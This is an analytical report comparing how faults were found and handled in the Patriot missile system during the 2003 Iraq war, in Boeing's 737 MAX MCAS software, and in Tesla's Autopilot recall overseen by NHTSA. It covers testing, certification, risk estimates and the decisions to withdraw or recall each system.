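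Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported Central Command's finding that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the misidentification or describe the violations. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quoted White's father, a former combat pilot, who did not hold the soldiers responsible. Even if they did break a rule, the system was poorly designed because an order to prepare could result in a missile launch.

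### What testing had shown before the war

In August 2003 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, began reviewing Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. The full report is classified, but according to the public summary (Defense Science Board, 2005), Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq. The task force was not surprised, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and support to fix it.

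The Army also knew that Patriot could misclassify targets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of Patriot assessments and test reports. A series of operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, nor was the problem covered in operators' training or procedures. The error that led to the Tornado's loss was already known. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

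Ding blames the way the Army buys software. Patriot's contractor, Raytheon, worked through design and development in a fixed order, and soldiers tried the system near the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley told him about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway.

Even a finished repair did not always reach the soldiers in time. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not given it priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer that long without restarting it.

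After an accident in a complex system, investigators will usually find a warning somewhere in its records, so a single old test report would prove little. The evidence about IFF is stronger because the problem kept recurring in exercises. The Army already had those results and had not acted on them, so more tests of the same kind would probably not have saved the Tornado.

Ding regards the ghost tracks as relatively unpredictable and doubts that developers could easily have found them. They depended on where units placed their radars and which aircraft flew past. An operational test with several batteries close together and many friendly aircraft overhead might have revealed them, but a test of one battery could not have.

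### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board task force noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war and that 60 Patriot batteries were in the region. It put the number of times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft "in the millions", so even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown.

The figures are approximate. Elsewhere the summary lists up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other countries, for a total of up to 62. If all 60 batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, or one shootdown per 1.2 million. Many flights must have been out of range of many batteries, though a battery could also have observed the same aircraft several times. If each flight had come within range of only one battery, the rate would have been one shootdown per 20,500 observations. Even then,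 testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without an error to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

The small number of enemy missiles made false alarms more dangerous. Patriot batteries engaged nine real ballistic missiles during the war, and the task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. (Dividing 41,000 flights by nine missiles gives about 4,600.) If the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms during the war, nearly as many as there were real missiles, and a crew that saw the missile symbol would have had good reason to doubt it.

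The task force wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In such an attack most tracks would be hostile, so the same error rate would produce few false alarms for each real missile. Over Iraq, nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The system had a long service record, but it was operating in conditions very different from those it was designed for.

Hawley and Ding give different figures for Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the war. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, of which two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. Ding counts three out of 12, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire.

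### Crews who trusted the automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley. He had warned about relying on automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper, and had argued unsuccessfully with the Army's developers over the automatic mode. He believes Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army complacent. It then staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less.

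That training consisted largely of drilling set routines, and crews had little practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. Hawley's 2007 report describes an organisational culture of "trusting the system without question". An operator's job had gradually changed from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer that controlled it, and people are poor at watching for rare errors over long periods. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he thought it could mean little more than having a person at the console.

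Hawley had an interest in showing that his warnings were right, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The RAF Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board task force found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

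Better training would probably have helped more with the F/A-18 than with the Tornado. An officer who thoroughly understood the automatic mode might have realised that a launcher on "ready" would fire. The Tornado's crew died because soldiers saw a missile symbol, received no IFF reply, and had one minute to decide without a wider picture of the airspace. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information.

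### Restricting or withdrawing a weapon in wartime

Taking Patriot out of service would have removed the danger it posed to friendly aircraft, but also left troops and bases without its protection. How much protection it gave is disputed. The Defense Science Board task force called its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where the system predicted they would land.

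According to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, an American research group, argued that Iraq had fired slower missiles that were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot had failed to cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The task force accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But it considered them somewhat demanding targets, because they had a short range and the coalition wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. Samson's objections make the record weaker evidence that Patriot could hit harder targets, but they don't show that the nine missiles would have been harmless.

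Patriot killed three coalition airmen, but it probably saved more coalition lives than it took. Although many missiles land without killing anyone, the single Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people, so the nine missiles would probably have killed more than three in total. Commanders could not know how many more missiles Iraq would fire, or whether any carried chemical weapons, so withdrawing every battery after the Tornado's loss would have been very risky. But they had less drastic options, some of which investigators recommended only after the war.

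| Measure | Likely effect on friendly aircraft | Cost to missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, as after the Tornado's loss | Adds a pause, but a launcher in automatic mode can fire as soon as it is ready | A short delay |
| Air Force permission for every shot, as after the F/A-18's loss | Moves the decision away from an isolated battery | Often too slow against ballistic missiles |
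| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18 | Small, if planners know which missiles the enemy has |
| An IFF check after take-off, and safe corridors for returning aircraft | The check would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault; corridors would help if they kept aircraft away from batteries | Little, but air and ground commanders must coordinate |
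| Withdrawing the batteries | Removes the risk from Patriot | All of its protection |

The standby order restricted how crews operated the system but did not fix the faults in IFF and target classification. It prevented automatic firing only until somebody made a launcher ready, which a crew would do when the computer reported a missile. Commanders had apparently not noticed this weakness. A trial in which one battery received a simulated missile track and an order to make its launchers ready could have exposed the problem before 2 April.

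After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can obtain permission. The restriction's effect on missile defence went untested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

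*Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, describes a better repair made after the war, a control called Weapon Safe. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby but without the drawbacks. An operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. With that control, the order to make launchers ready would not by itself have fired the missile that killed White, although a crew who believed the false track might still have consented.

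The Army also changed its training so that soldiers learned to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. According to Hawley, operational tests of later software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

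## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Withdrawing Patriot from Iraq would have left troops exposed to missiles. Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, a short-haul airliner that entered service in May 2017, posed no such danger, but most aviation regulators let it keep flying until a second one crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a false sensor reading led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

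MCAS was conventional software, but Boeing made two mistakes with it that developers of machine-learning systems can also make. Boeing changed MCAS late in development without redoing the safety analysis, and did not tell pilots that the software existed.

### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the 737 sat too low for the new engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

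In one certification test, a tight turn at high speed, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt its resistance slacken. FAA rules require a smooth change in force. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. These did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes its purpose as keeping the MAX's handling consistent with earlier 737s. Consistent handling also served Boeing's commercial aim of letting 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training.

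Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites a count of at least 140 damaged sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors, had limited power and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. Its pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls, whereas MAX pilots had to carry out a separate emergency procedure.

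### The change of March 2016

As first designed, the MAX's MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only at high speed and when both g-force and angle of attack were high, so a false angle reading in ordinary flight would not have set it off.

In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so engineers let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. The new version could also act without a high g-force, so one faulty sensor could now trigger it soon after take-off.

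Managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign and did not repeat it. Its table of hazards still gave the earlier limits on MCAS. Boeing had judged that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation. But MCAS could activate again each time the pilots corrected it, and if they reversed only part of each movement, the stabiliser would move further out of position each time.

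Some Boeing engineers had asked about these dangers. In December 2015, one asked whether a single failed sensor could make MCAS act in error. In June 2016, after MCAS counteracted a test pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that a false reading did not call for a redesign and that the small changes they had agreed needed no further flight tests.

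As with Patriot, a few early warnings prove little by themselves. The failure to repeat the analysis is stronger evidence against Boeing, because the company needed no foresight to see that an analysis of a 0.6-degree system might not hold for a 2.5-degree one.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. However, an international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents. Both accounts can be true, because a pilot on a test flight may see the stabiliser move without knowing that the analysis an engineer is reading describes a weaker system.

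The Joint Authorities Technical Review included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, and warns about software that engineers write for one situation and then modify for another. The MCAS redesign escaped proper assessment even though Boeing could have summarised it in a few lines. Nobody could write such a summary of how retraining changes a neural network.

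### How the FAA came to approve it

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the Boeing employees who check compliance on its behalf. It had originally kept the approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

The FAA also had incomplete information about what it was delegating. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA accepted this plan. Boeing responds that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had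 not hidden MCAS from regulators, but concluded that it had played the system down.

The certification process produced 88 "issue papers", which examine particular features of a design, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers would probably have required one on MCAS if they had fully understood the system. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

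AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported the panel's finding that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who did delegated work. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the project (Insurance Journal, 2019). It did not recommend ending delegation, and no regulator could employ enough experts to check every part of an airliner itself. But delegation depends on the regulator knowing which parts it should check itself. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's description of MCAS to make that decision, and Boeing had a financial reason to make the system sound familiar.

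Aviation rules made this easier. The FAA approved the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the areas it had changed and those affected by the changes. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that it did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or their effect on crews. The FAA's draft review in February 2019 found no breach of its regulations.

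The MAX shows that a manufacturer can comply with approval rules and still sell a dangerous aircraft, but not that approval before sale is useless. The panel noted that airliners worldwide had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and said certification had played a major part in that record.

### The fault and the alarms

If MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, Boeing expected pilots to treat the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for. It assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would recognise and counter it within four seconds.

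But a failed angle-of-attack sensor causes several other problems at once. The control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments may show different speeds and altitudes. The crew has to decide which warnings to believe while the nose is dropping. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had not examined how these alarms would affect the pilots' response, either in its safety assessment or in its simulator tests. Boeing had tested the unwanted nose-down movement without the sensor failure most likely to cause it. A few simulator sessions with ordinary airline crews, starting with a false sensor reading, would probably have shown that four seconds was too optimistic.

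In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record that it had told the FAA. The MAX's former chief project engineer told the committee that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. But the pilot in the test did intervene, and was too slow. One slow response isn't enough to estimate how often crews would fail, but a test pilot in a simulator is probably more prepared for trouble than an airline pilot on a routine flight.

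After the first crash, a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a trained pilot was part of the system. In effect, pilots were the fallback for MCAS, although Boeing had removed mention of MCAS from their manual. Indonesian investigators later noted that a crew who didn't know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim.

### After the Lion Air crash

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that gave a false high reading. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely.

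On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved without a command and any of nine listed signs appeared. This was a recall with a temporary remedy, since the FAA had decided that Boeing would also have to change the design.

The directive did not mention MCAS, which FAA staff had named in a draft and then removed. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought the directive clearly insufficient. It did not explain how MCAS used the sensor, it required no training, and its list of signs was too general to help pilots identify the fault. Three days after the directive was issued, Boeing responded to requests from airlines by sending them a description of MCAS, which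 most MAX pilots had never heard of.

On 27 November Boeing told the American Airlines pilots that new software might be ready in about six weeks.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

In December the FAA estimated how many more crashes MCAS would cause if Boeing did not fix it, using the standard method that its *TARAM Handbook* prescribes for safety problems in airliners already in service. It predicted about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the exact figure as 15.4 and the fleet's life as about 45 years, whereas the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives 30 years. Depending on which fleet life is used, this is one crash every two or three years.

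The FAA had to decide whether the MAX could safely fly until it was fixed, not whether 15 crashes were acceptable. It expected a fix by July 2019. The total of 15 assumed 4,800 aircraft flying for decades, while only about 240 were in service when the Lion Air flight crashed.

A rough calculation shows how the estimate could make this seem reasonable. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one every 9,400 aircraft-years. Four hundred aircraft flying for eight months add up to about 267 aircraft-years, so on the FAA's figures the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3%.

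The MAX's actual record was much worse. Even if all 240 aircraft had flown for all 17 months before the Lion Air crash, they would have completed only 340 aircraft-years, with one crash. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the next 267 aircraft-years was about 54%. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the FAA's estimate also allowed for the effect of the new directive. But the directive would have had to prevent about 96% of crashes to reduce the risk from 54% to 3%.

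The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. If the true figure were one in ten, the same method would predict ten times as many crashes, or 154. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. Other crews may have dealt with the fault without anyone noticing, and the two known crews did not have the directive. Even so, the known cases gave little support for the FAA's assumption.

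The FAA used the analysis to support a mandatory redesign while the aircraft kept flying. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that the FAA had known from the start that the MAX was unsafe, and that the analysis helped it decide what to do. He added that such analyses often overstate the danger. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft. He said similar analyses for other airliners had predicted ten accidents or fewer.

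Regulators have to tolerate some risk while engineers prepare a repair. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's response was in line with its usual process, though he saw room for improvement. The National Academies' experts made 13 recommendations for improving the method. But the FAA would not discuss the 2018 assessment with them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

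The committee called the decision to keep flying a gamble with the public's safety. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the estimate of 15 crashes came from the FAA.

The FAA also had options between issuing a directive and grounding the fleet. It could have told pilots what MCAS did and required them to practise handling its failure in a simulator. It could also have stopped deliveries, which would have kept the number of people at risk from growing. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

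### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false angle-of-attack reading. All 157 people on board died. China grounded the MAX the next day, and other countries soon followed.

The FAA waited for more evidence before grounding the MAX in the United States on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. It had completed a second risk assessment on 12 March, while investigators worked overnight on satellite data from the second flight, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

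Very little of the delay was spent finding the fault. By 7 November the FAA knew that a false sensor reading had caused MCAS to push the Lion Air aircraft's nose down. The remaining four months were spent deciding what to do and rewriting the software. In its testimony that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA described its response to both crashes as "data-driven". Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before it could be approved, but after the Lion Air crash the FAA in effect required proof that it was too dangerous to fly, even though the crash had already discredited the evidence for approving it.

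The US grounding lasted about 20 months, until 18 November 2020. Boeing had to show that MCAS no longer depended on one sensor and could not keep pushing the nose down, the first two safety issues in the FAA's (2021) review. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid from the beginning. An independent board of specialists reviewed the redesign.

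Boeing had expected the repair to take six weeks, but it took nearly two years to reach service. Changing the software was only part of the work, because the FAA could no longer rely on the assumptions behind the original approval. Airlines returned to older software on the A320 in 2025, but they could not do the same with the MAX because it had never had a sound version of MCAS, and without MCAS its handling would not have met the FAA's rules.

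The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and estimates of the indirect cost reach $60 billion. Boeing stopped building the aircraft in January 2020. From March 2020 the pandemic also hurt airlines and aircraft makers, so it is hard to separate those losses from the losses caused by the grounding. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would also have been expensive, since the aircraft would still have needed new software and a new safety assessment, but it would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight.

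Regulators could enforce the grounding because every airliner is registered and needs a certificate to fly, and regulators know which airline operates it. An order to a few dozen airlines covered all 387 aircraft. Airlines could also use older 737s and other aircraft, or move passengers to other flights, so the grounding caused cancellations without stopping air travel. American Airlines had only 24 MAXs at the time of the first crash. It would have been much harder to replace the 4,800 that the FAA expected to be in service eventually.

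## Tesla's Autopilot recall, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars with Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Autopilot stayed in use during the recall, unlike the 737 MAX. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Four months later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

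Unlike Patriot or MCAS, Autopilot is a learned system that uses neural networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and obstacles. But the recall dealt with a more conventional part of its design, the warnings and checks that Tesla relied on to keep drivers watching the road.

### How a US vehicle recall works

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a car may be in use before NHTSA checks it. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an "audit query" the same day. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA wants to see the technical data behind the certification and find out how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

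The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, though the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reported that only 45 were registered in Texas. In August NHTSA had given Amazon's Zoox, whose taxis also lack driver's controls, an exemption to charge passengers in Las Vegas. Tesla instead certified its cars as compliant. Even if NHTSA finds the certification sound, its query may reveal little about how well the software drives, because it concerns compliance with standards for parts such as brake pedals and mirrors.

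NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for faults in cars already on the road. It learns of them from owners' complaints, news reports and carmakers. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. If the office sees a possible pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the carmaker for data. A carmaker that does not answer fully can face daily fines. If the concern remains, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it may test vehicles and compare them with other carmakers' models.

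The maker can then file a recall. If it refuses, NHTSA can order one, but makers usually file first. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy is adequate, it opens a recall query, as it did for Autopilot and later for Waymo's driverless taxis.

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation on 13 August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022, the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reported that these crashes had injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for an inattentive driver to take over.

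Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. During the last two of those months, Tesla and NHTSA officials discussed the agency's tentative conclusions and Tesla's proposed software changes.

### What NHTSA found in the crashes

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the engineering analysis, covers 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off. They sorted the remaining 467 into three types:

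- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway.
- In 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the roadway.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal and killed 14 people. All 13 were of the first type.

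NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA examined drivers' reactions, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

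One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y on Autopilot was travelling at highway speed along a rural road with cross traffic when it struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so Tesla's checks measured something other than attention, such as whether a driver's hands were on the wheel. In Arnold and Toner's terms, this is a failure of specification. Engineers could have confirmed that every warning appeared on schedule without learning whether drivers were watching the road. To learn that, they would have needed to observe ordinary owners for months, long enough for the owners to start trusting the system as the Patriot crews had trusted theirs.

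Other features made inattention more likely. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and stopped steering if the driver persisted. The other makers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers used words such as "assist" and "team".

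The steering design also contributed to the third type of crash. If a driver nudged the wheel too hard, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but stopped helping the driver stay in the lane, even if the driver had not noticed the change. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

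### Tesla's defence

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company, while "not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis, filed the recall voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Tesla described the defect narrowly, saying that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It maintained that the driver operates the car at all times, and must keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot does not make its cars self-driving.

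Tesla also argued that Autopilot prevents crashes. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes Tesla's figures for the last quarter of 2022, which were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million miles without it. By those figures, driving with Autopilot would be about three and a half times safer.

The comparison is weak. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering mainly for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or pedestrians and fewer crashes per mile anyway. A fair comparison would need figures for the same roads in similar weather. NHTSA also found that Tesla does not learn of every crash. It mostly receives data on those in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Both published rates therefore leave out many crashes, so the undercounting may not explain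 the gap between them.

NHTSA based its case for a defect on the circumstances of the crashes and on a comparison with other makers' designs, which led it to call Tesla an "industry outlier". It did not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. It had no reliable crash rate for the system, and people without driver assistance also look away from the road. The case still seems a sound basis for a recall, because even if Autopilot saved lives on balance, Tesla could have kept that benefit while monitoring drivers better.

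It is harder to decide when a driver's mistake counts as a defect in the car. In March 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall 2.26 million Teslas over unintended acceleration, which it linked to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, CNA reported. The agency found no evidence of a safety defect. With Autopilot, however, it concluded that the misuse was foreseeable and that the design encouraged it. Boeing made a similar mistake when it treated pilots as the fallback for MCAS without checking how they would react to a failed sensor.

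### A remedy in five parts

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes, which the table summarises.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the automatic steering is off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With it on, an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold, and drivers can switch it on or off |
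| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls | Drivers can still use Autopilot there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed how sensitive this monitoring was |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Acts only after repeated lapses that the car detects |
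| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The update spread quickly. Tesla began installing it in new cars on 7 December 2023 and expected to start sending it to existing ones on or shortly after 12 December. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars in Tesla's first report, or 90% of those recalled, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, or almost 99%. Very few recalls that require a visit to a garage could match that. But a car counts as repaired in these figures once it has received the software, even if its owner never turns on the optional setting.

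### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Cars with the remedy were still crashing, and NHTSA's preliminary tests of such cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address problems raised in the investigation, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

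In the tests, NHTSA covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the remedy, and found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began. This suggests that the remedy did little to make warnings come sooner when the camera could not see the driver, though it may have had an effect when the camera could. Some of the recalled cars may have had no cabin camera, since NHTSA asked Tesla which of them did. The testers also found that they could turn off the single-pull setting while driving.

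By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy, none of which it listed as causing an injury. They fell into the same three types as before:

| Type of crash | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hits a vehicle, person or object | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car loses its grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally switches off the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
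| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions barely changed. If the single-pull setting had prevented most crashes of the third type, that type should have become rarer relative to the other two. But a sample of 20 crashes could reveal only a large shift, and the proportions would also have stayed similar if the remedy had reduced all three types equally.

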